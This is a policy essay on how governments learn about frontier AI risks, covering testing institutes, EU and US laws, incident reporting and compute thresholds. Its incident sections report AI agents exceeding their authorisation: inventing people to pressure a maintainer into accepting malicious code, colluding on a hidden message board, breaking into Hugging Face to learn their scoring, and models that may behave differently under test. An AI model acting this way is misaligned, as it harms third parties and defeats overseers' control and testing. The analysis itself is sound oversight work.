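CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was renamed because President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's main government contact for testing. The centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual budget.

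The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has access to companies' models through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has renegotiated the agreements it has had with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. CAISI can evaluate these companies' models before release, and Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that it will do so in classified environments. There, testers can check a model's answers against weapons secrets that the government could not give to a developer, so on this point the central authority may know more than the developer, Hayek's "man on the spot".

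Classified tests produce few public results, and much of what the centre has published concerns Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without needing permission. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round the safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. In July 2026 the centre and AISI jointly found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, was behind the leading closed American models in cyber abilities.

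In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give security agencies 30 days' early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The administration kept the details confidential, and in September a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

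Ten days after the order, Anthropic said that the Commerce Department had told it to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The stated grounds were "national security", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The suspension cannot have lasted long, since Anthropic was adjusting Fable 5's safeguards for its users about two months later. The stated reason is too vague to show whether officials acted on a test result or a suspicion. Acting on a test result would be good evidence that a government can learn about a danger in time to act, while acting on a suspicion would be an example of the guesswork that Depp and Dickinson complain about.

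### Europe can insist

The European Union has legal powers that the British and American testers lack. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one, and to assess and reduce the most serious risks. For the first year the Commission could not punish developers, so its AI Office collected information and held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them.

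Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, access a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and ask for a model's withdrawal from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Detailed rules followed on 10 August, covering how a developer must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts to help (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

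Within the month, the Commission used its new powers to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nemko Digital, which advises companies on AI rules, reports that the requests covered topics including protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of use. The Commission did not name the companies.

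A demand of this kind works best when officials already know what to ask. Under the provision reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must specify the information the Commission wants. Suppose the Commission had asked Anthropic in early 2026 whether its filters against biological weapons withstood attack. Anthropic could truthfully have answered yes while contractors' traffic went unfiltered. Asking which traffic the filters did not cover would have exposed the gap, if anyone in the company had known of it. But that question would occur mainly to someone who had run such a system.

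The Commission may not have enough people of that sort. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe. That is little more than one person for each company that received a request. Lawfare also describes the office as short of resources for the work the law requires.

Legal authority did not get Europe access to Mythos first either. AISI tested it in April without any power to demand access. The Commission's powers were not yet in force, and Anthropic offered access to the EU's cyber security agency only later. Developers have a reason to invite AISI in, because its attacks help them improve their products. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks safeguards, said of the companies, "They actually strengthen their system with us." This looks like the active cooperation that Hayek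 had in mind. Developers might be less willing to cooperate with a tester who could also fine them, but they can withdraw a voluntary invitation just when the results become embarrassing.

### An accident in London

In July 2026, AISI learned something new by accident, a few days late. It was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking ability. Seven models made 122 attempts between them. To measure their full ability, AISI had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

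In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools.) In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

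Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would take such actions elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one line of activity, and agents in later runs found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also set up the task wrongly in some runs, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond its instructions.

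The activity began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI admits it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that it was too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still safe. It had received a hint in April, when an agent in a supposedly sealed test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators.

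AISI, a government laboratory with more than 100 technical staff, missed what was happening on its own machines for three days. Hayek argued that central bodies tend to overlook such details of time and place. But AISI also produced new knowledge. It says it had never seen an agent target real people in this way, and that the behaviour was more severe than it had expected. It is unclear whether Anthropic already suspected such behaviour. AISI then turned the accident into a test it could repeat safely, and in September it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than the company's earlier models.

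### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

The same month, OpenAI agents in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR, the nonprofit that had earlier reviewed Anthropic's risk report, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring them.

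METR's findings show how much a competent outsider can find out within weeks. But nobody can count agents or study their reasoning without records of what the agents did, and the developer holds those records. A government would need the same records to check METR's figures.

On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Knowledge of the danger was thus scattered within a single firm, and the people who had it could not get executives to act on it. The public learned of the warnings from a newspaper two months after the July break-in.

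California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If so, the relevant facts were available before the attack, and an official could in principle have asked for them. But if the attack surprised even well-informed engineers, a reporting rule would not have helped, and only better experiments could have revealed the danger. The state can obtain internal messages and question witnesses in the lawsuit, so the case may settle who knew what, though only long after the attack.

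Anthropic's response to its own incidents also shows how much governments depend on developers for information. Anthropic searched a large set of its test transcripts for signs that a model had reached the open internet, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew of and no others as severe. In all four, an outside partner had built the test. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. No government could have made this search, because none had the transcripts. The search did not cover the runs at AISI, which Anthropic planned to assess separately.

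### When a firm has to report

A duty to report incidents should bring such facts to officials without their having to ask, but it is hard to decide what counts as an incident.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "serious incident" without undue delay. This means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to harms such as death or serious damage to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. "Indirectly" could cover a great deal. If a hospital's chatbot gives bad advice and a patient dies, the company that trained the underlying model may never hear about it, and if it does, it still has to decide whether the model was a cause.

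The definition also seems to leave out near misses. The agent in London tried to plant malicious code and failed because a volunteer was careful, so on an ordinary reading it caused no serious harm. Yet AISI thought the margin had been narrow in several cases, and regulators could learn more from one such near miss than from many minor harms. Whether the break-in at Hugging Face counts depends on how much damage to a company's systems amounts to "serious harm to property".

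California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses a different trigger for reporting. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Several of the listed incidents count only if they cause death or injury, which a break-in at a software platform seldom does. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a secret message board among agents qualifies.

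New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days, but its duties are not due to begin until January 2027. California's office must publish an anonymised summary of the reports it receives every year, also starting in 2027, but the reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. So in December 2026 the public can't yet tell how much information either law will give governments.

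A lower threshold would catch more near misses. But AI agents do unexpected things constantly, and an office that received a report each time would have to summarise the reports by category, losing the details that made any one of them important. Hayek made the same complaint about statistics. Legislators could reduce the problem by naming a few kinds of near miss, such as an agent gaining access to an outside computer without permission, and requiring a report whether or not anyone is harmed.

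### Promises and subpoenas

The United States has no federal law like Europe's. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, but gives no dates.

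The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the president's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", and must announce how it will introduce controls to keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

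These commitments might have helped at OpenAI, where problems arose partly because warnings did not get far enough. A board committee that hears from an outside auditor is more likely to learn what worries engineers. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the dated commitments requires a company to share its auditor's findings with the government. The accord may therefore help firms learn more about themselves without giving officials much information.

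The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has been more forceful. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission didn't need a new AI law because it already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

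A subpoena can uncover evidence that a model test cannot, such as a warning in an email or a decision to skip a precaution. The commission can also use one against a firm that does not want to cooperate. But its investigation is limited to possible harm to consumers, and most of the people whom a dangerous model might hurt are not its developer's customers. The commission has not published what it has learned.

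### Models that outsiders never see

Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that these models have proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest ones can be released safely. Some are debating whether to release future frontier models at all.

The largest gap in what governments can see is models that developers keep in-house. The American agreements provide for evaluations before public release, so a model that its developer never plans to release does not reach that point. Keeping a model in-house protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does not remove every danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an OpenAI evaluation, and the actions that AISI detected also happened during testing. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a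 model internal does not make it safe.

Some rules do apply earlier. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission while a model is still in development. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These provisions are useful, but a summary contains the developer's own view of its model. AISI and CAISI made most of their discoveries by attacking safeguards or repeating tests, which officials cannot do without access to the model. A quarterly summary may also describe a system the developer has already replaced.

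Ball's idea of a preview is weaker for the same reason. If officials have not seen the most advanced models, the preview starts only when a developer chooses to show them, and officials then have less time before open-weight models catch up than the public figures suggest.

### Hiring people who know

Much of what a tester needs to know is tacit, such as a feel for when a result looks wrong, so a government has to attract people who have trained models themselves. Critics doubt that it can compete for them. AISI pays everyone except its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), but many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

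Ball observes that the British and American institutes both managed to hire able people despite the obstacles, a significant concession from an opponent of a central AI agency. Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the British institute, AISI, used to lead a team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Others came from the intelligence agencies, and some call the job a "tour of duty".

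It is less clear whether other governments could repeat this, or whether AISI could do the same on a much larger scale. A few dozen idealists may accept a large pay cut to work together in a small organisation designed to run like a start-up, but a licensing agency with thousands of forms to process would attract different people. Know-how also goes out of date quickly, so AISI has to keep recruiting from the companies it tests, which creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining. A young researcher's hope of working for a developer in two years' time is harder to deal with, because selling shares would not remove it.

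## Have legal thresholds picked out the right models?

Before officials can test a model or question its developer, a law has to define which models and developers it covers. Most frontier AI laws do this with a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Lawmakers set these thresholds in advance, so later models are a fair test of the critics' claim that officials who write AI rules can only guess.

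### What the number counts

Training a model takes many additions and multiplications, which engineers call floating-point operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ of these operations, and the usual American threshold is 10²⁶, ten times as many.

Nobody counts the operations one by one. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, describe two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware:

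operations = chips × top speed of each chip × training time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The other method starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

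Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 67 days to perform that many operations, a normal length for a large training run. Across models whose developers disclosed enough to use both methods, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That is accurate enough for thresholds a factor of ten apart, though people could still dispute whether a model close to a threshold exceeds it.

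### Why lawmakers chose it

A developer knows roughly how much computation training a model will take before anyone can know what the model will do. Erben and colleagues think a developer can usually be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the main training run starts, and the run takes months. No capability evaluation can give such early warning, because there is no model to evaluate yet. Outsiders can also check the figure without seeing the model, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long.

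A high threshold also spares small firms. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of 10²⁵ operations at tens of millions of euros.

The computation used to train a model had tracked its ability well. In Erben and colleagues' results for 231 language models, larger training runs produced models that were better at predicting the next piece of text. Caputo (2025) writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the pattern was regular enough for developers to roughly forecast a model's performance and invest huge sums based on that forecast. In Hayek's terms this was scientific knowledge, a general rule that experts had measured and that an official could apply without knowing the conditions inside a particular firm.

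But the rule described average performance. Computation is a poor guide to how well a model does any single task, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. That includes tasks like fixing a failed virology experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above 10²⁶ operations especially likely to be able to cause a catastrophe. American lawmakers used the number as a rough label for the generation of models after GPT-4, which they expected to be worth watching.

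### The numbers in each law

| Law | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | More than 10²⁶ operations; also data centres capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption that a model is among the most capable | In force; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
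| California SB 1047, 2024 | More than 10²⁶ operations and, after an amendment, more than $100 million in computing costs | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training; heavier duties for firms with annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, final version, 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for firms with annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

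American legislators kept the 2023 order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but changed the tests used with it. Critics of SB 1047 objected that it would soon cover ordinary models because computing gets cheaper every year, so its drafters added a test based on training cost. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses revenue instead. Any firm that trains a model above the threshold must publish a basic report on it, but only firms with more than $500 million in revenue must also write and follow a full safety framework.

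New York's RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it, covered models above 10²⁶ operations that had cost more than $100 million in computing, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered smaller models trained on the output of such a model, a technique called distillation. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) adds that this applied only if the distillation had cost more than $5 million. The final version uses California's two triggers instead, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says both states' laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge.

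The revenue test protects small firms, but it can also benefit a rich one. A start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors but has no revenue yet would have only the lighter duties, however capable its model is.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto and weeks after the EU's AI Act entered into force. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to teach the model to work through a problem before answering. Many people had expected its next frontier model to be a much larger version of GPT-4. At mathematics and programming, o1 was far better than earlier models, and other leading developers soon adopted the same approach.

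Reasoning models weakened the link between the count of training computation and ability in two ways. First, a small amount of later training could now add a great deal of ability. When lawmakers first wrote compute thresholds, developers spent about 99% of a model's training computation on teaching it to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025, observers put the share for later training at 10% to 20%. Erben and colleagues describe a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that took about 2% as much computation as the original run.

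The second was that a reasoning model does better when it has longer to think. A customer who pays for an hour of computation per question gets better results than one who pays for a minute, and AISI saw the same effect in its cyber tests. A count of training operations does not include the computation used to answer questions.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computation went into o1, and Ball and Ramakrishnan report disagreement about whether SB 1047 would have covered it. They think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a much smaller version, even though it beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full o1 in those subjects within months and was probably also below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Ball, thresholds designed before reasoning models did not account for them.

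DeepSeek disclosed more about R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025 that rivalled o1 on many tests. It trained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 chips in under two months. If those chips had the same top speed as Meta's and ran at 40% utilisation, two months of training would take about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Erben and colleagues put later training at about 20% of R1's total, which raises the estimate to about 5.3 × 10²⁴. That is roughly half the European threshold and a twentieth of the American one.

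R1 also shows a weakness in a second European threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. R1's later training took about a quarter as much computation as the original run (20% of the total against 80%). A company that downloaded a similar base model and trained it to reason in the same way would therefore normally stay below the threshold.

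More efficient methods have the same effect, but more gradually. Ball reports that they cut the computation needed for a given ability to roughly a quarter each year. At that rate, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 6 × 10²⁴ two years later, which is below even the European threshold.

### Ordinary models above the line

The thresholds also began to cover too many models. The computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the world's largest training run would be a tenth the size of the largest run about a year and a half later.

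The leading developers' computing power has grown so much since 2023 that the legal thresholds are now small by comparison. If OpenAI had put all the computing power that Epoch AI estimated it had at the end of 2025 into a single training run at 40% utilisation, it would have passed 10²⁵ operations in about four hours and 10²⁶ in about 40. No developer would do that, because it needs most of its chips to serve customers and run experiments.

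Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ operations on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates ran from 25 to 2,007. The EU's AI Office had 40 people working on safety, enough to give each of 25 models one person's full attention, but 2,007 models would have left each person with about 50. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months, which suggests that the true number was nearer the bottom of the range.

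A lower EU threshold of 10²³ operations helps to identify general-purpose models of any kind, whose providers have lighter duties. When the Commission published this threshold in July 2025, Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might have reached it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

### A filter, with and without an appeal

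Defenders of thresholds say that thresholds only need to determine which models officials examine first. Doctors use cheap screening tests in the same way, and accept some false alarms because a better test follows.

Under European law, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations can argue that it is not among the most capable, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. R1 could come under the rules this way. Among other factors, the Commission may consider the number of users, and CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal for measuring it.

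This is a good answer to the complaint about ordinary models, since the developer has both the evidence and a reason to produce it. It is less convincing for models that the threshold misses, because officials in Brussels have to notice how capable a model is before they can designate it. Lawmakers had chosen a count of operations so that officials would not need to know a model's capabilities first. R1 was world news within days of its release, but a less famous model might go unnoticed for months.

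California's law has no such second route. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered some models below 10²⁶ operations, but legislators removed them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). If a model like o1-mini falls below the threshold, its developer does not have to publish a safety report on it, however capable it is. The law's whistleblower protections are wider, covering staff who report a catastrophic risk from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including the small ones. The Legislature also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might become dangerous, and that it might then need to pass another law.

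The thresholds have been better at picking out firms than models. A firm that trains a single model above 10²⁶ operations becomes a frontier developer under SB 53, even if its most worrying model is smaller. Caputo feared that reasoning would let many more companies reach the frontier and that regulators could no longer keep track of them. DeepSeek's success supports that fear. But the five largest developers still spend more on computing every year, and any sensible threshold would cover them.

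### How good were the guesses?

The European threshold fitted the models that existed when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. GPT-4 and its closest rivals had used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, and nearly all other models had used fewer. The American threshold was intentionally higher than the total for any of these models. Both thresholds relied on the best-measured regularity in the field, so neither was a blind guess.

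The guess was that this regularity would continue, and it did for about nine months. The European threshold was about two times too high to cover a model like R1, and the American one about 19 times too high. The European threshold also became too low to single out the most advanced models, and by a larger factor. If the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, a threshold would have had to rise 25- to 43-fold from December 2023 to April 2026 to keep its place relative to them.

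No single number can correct both errors, because one requires a lower threshold and the other a higher one. Which error matters more depends on the government's aim. If it wants early notice of new abilities, it needs a threshold that rises with the frontier. If it wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, it needs one that falls as training becomes more efficient, and it will have to examine a great many models. Erben and colleagues recommend the first aim. They would raise the European threshold to 10²⁶, which should limit it to the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would deal with older abilities in other ways.

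In the summer of 2024, while California's legislators were debating SB 1047, engineers at OpenAI were already building o1. Only a few people at the company knew the fact that would have changed the debate, and this was the kind of temporary, local knowledge that Hayek described in 1945. Independent specialists did not foresee the change either. Erben and colleagues say that a year earlier they would probably not have expected later training to take such a large share of the computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want the law to cover firms instead of models, concede that nobody has found a property of models that would work better than computation.

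On this evidence, Depp and Dickinson are right that officials had to guess about the future. But a measurement that is right for nine months and then partly wrong is more useful than the word "guess" suggests. The mistakes have also done relatively little harm so far, at least where the thresholds covered too many models, because crossing a threshold mainly obliges a developer to assess a model and report on it. The harm from missing a model is harder to judge, since officials do not receive reports on the models they missed.

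### Slow corrections

The critics have a stronger case about updating the threshold. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to adjust it when technology changes, and lets it do so by delegated act, without a new law. In the summer of 2025, MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported that the Commission would brief national governments on its plans that September. In a study published in October, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold and reviewing it twice a year. By April 2026, Bertuzzi reported, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was then 28 months old, and the Commission was due to gain the power to fine those who ignored it four months later.

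The 2023 US executive order called for the Commerce Secretary to replace its thresholds with better ones, but President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, before that happened.

In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, 15 months after the governor signed the law. It has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. The Legislature would have to pass another bill to change the threshold. New York may be able to move faster, because its law gives rulemaking power to a new state office, as Pozza and colleagues note.

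American legislators have corrected some mistakes in later bills. SB 53 expressly counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which closes part of the gap that o1 exposed a year earlier. The bill still leaves out the computation a model uses when answering questions, and R1 would have stayed below the threshold even with its later training counted.

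An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among a series of changes made "to address opposition concerns". So the law is slow to correct partly because its opponents did not want an official to be able to change it quickly. Companies' wish for stable rules is reasonable, since they plan training runs months ahead and want to know which rules will apply. Hayek also wanted governments to bind themselves to rules that people could know in advance, but when the facts change, a rule that officials cannot easily change will stay wrong for longer.

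A formula might avoid some of this conflict. Erben and colleagues consider a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would rise automatically. But developers could not be sure where the threshold would be next year, and a leading firm could move it by choosing when to disclose its largest run. The formula also would not help catch the next model that needs unusually little computation.

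## Which kinds of rule need the least central knowledge?

A compute threshold settles only which developers a law covers. Lawmakers must also decide what those developers have to do, and some duties require the government to know far more than other duties do. An official who prescribes an exact test for dangerous capabilities has to know which test reveals them. A court that makes a developer pay for an accident may need to know only who caused it and how much harm it did. But when the government doesn't need the knowledge, someone else must have both the knowledge and a reason to use it.

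### Exact procedures and broad aims

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing a requirement. A rule prescribes or forbids a particular behaviour, like a speed limit of 70 miles an hour. A principle states an aim, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and drivers have to work out what that means on a wet night. For a frontier developer, a rule might require testing each model by a named protocol, while a principle might require models to be safe and secure.

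Whoever writes a rule has to know at the time what adequate behaviour would be, whereas writing a principle requires knowing only the aim. Under a principle, developers choose the means using what they know about their own models, and an official judges the result later, when more people may understand the problem. For example, a duty to use the best available test would still apply if Anthropic dropped its test of DNA fragments, as it plans to do.

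With rules, though, a developer can tell in advance whether it is complying, and an official can check cheaply. But a firm may obey the wording and defeat the purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars carried software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A frontier model that detects a test and behaves differently could similarly mislead an inspector, even if nobody at the company intended it.

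How well a principle works depends on the official who judges whether a firm has met it. A developer that wants to save money can argue that a cheap precaution makes its model "safe and secure", and the official has to know enough to disagree. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. That seems plausible, since a reader can find a flaw in an argument without being able to write a better one. METR found such a flaw in Anthropic's argument about automated research. But reviewers can assess only the information the developer gives them.

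Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to begin mostly with principles, have regulators and outsiders watch closely how developers apply them, and move towards rules as good practice becomes clear. They also assume that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety measures, and that developers' interests differ from the public's. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start.

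Legislators would also choose the level of detail separately for each requirement. They can already set an exact deadline for reporting an incident, such as 72 hours, because no discovery about AI will make a fixed time limit the wrong kind of rule. Nobody can yet specify tests for dangerous biological capabilities as exactly. Legislators can also put the principle in a statute and leave the details to an agency or a standards body, which can change them more easily.

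The history of nuclear power suggests that better expertise may not solve the problem. American regulators at first imposed specific requirements on power plants. After the accident at Three Mile Island it became clear that these did not prevent serious accidents, although operators found them very burdensome, and from the 1990s the regulator moved towards principles. AI regulators began with less expertise than the industry, but Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators began with more, because the American military had developed the technology.

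Existing AI laws mix the two approaches. The EU's duty to assess and reduce the most serious risks is a principle, and California's requirement that large developers write and follow their own safety frameworks is in effect one too. The reporting duties are more like rules, and they have gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that officials should interpret the EU's reporting duty according to its purpose, so that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are reported. This would cover more of the incidents that matter, but developers would find it harder to predict what officials will demand, and Hayek distrusted that kind of official discretion.

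### Making developers pay for accidents

Under tort law, a court can leave the choice of precautions to the developer and make it pay for any harm. Dickinson's case for relying on judges instead of legislators is based on this body of law, and economists have studied how much knowledge it requires.

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, distinguishes two versions of liability. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under the negligence rule, they pay only if they took less care than a court thinks they should have. American courts use negligence for most accidents and strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

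Let x be what a developer spends on precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the total x + p(x)h is as small as possible. Suppose an accident would cost its victims $1 billion and the developer has four options:

| Precautions | Yearly cost | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $20 million | $20 million |
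| A filter | $5 million | 1% | $10 million | $15 million |
| A filter and monitoring | $9 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $14 million |
| A filter, monitoring and checks on every user | $20 million | 0.3% | $3 million | $23 million |

Under strict liability, the developer expects to bear the total, so it chooses the filter and monitoring. The court doesn't need the figures in this table, because it only has to measure the harm after an accident. Under negligence, the court has to work out whether monitoring is worth its cost and whether the developer did it. If the judge wrongly thinks a filter is enough, the developer can spend $5 million and owe nothing when an accident happens, so it has no reason to add monitoring.

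Negligence also misses anything that courts leave out of the standard of care. A developer that takes proper care with each release pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it has too little reason to release less often. Shavell mentions research and development as another activity that courts would find hard to include in the standard. Strict liability covers all such activities without anyone having to define them.

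On this account, strict liability seems ideal for a government that knows very little. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, explains why governments still regulate many dangers directly. The choice between liability and regulation depends on whether the regulator or the private parties know more about the risk, whether those who do harm could pay for all of it, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

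A frontier developer usually knows more than an official about what a safeguard costs and how it affects the product. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to use that knowledge and to look for more, so on the whole the knowledge problem is an argument for liability. But liability cannot make the developer act on facts that only an intelligence agency has, such as which group is trying to make a weapon.

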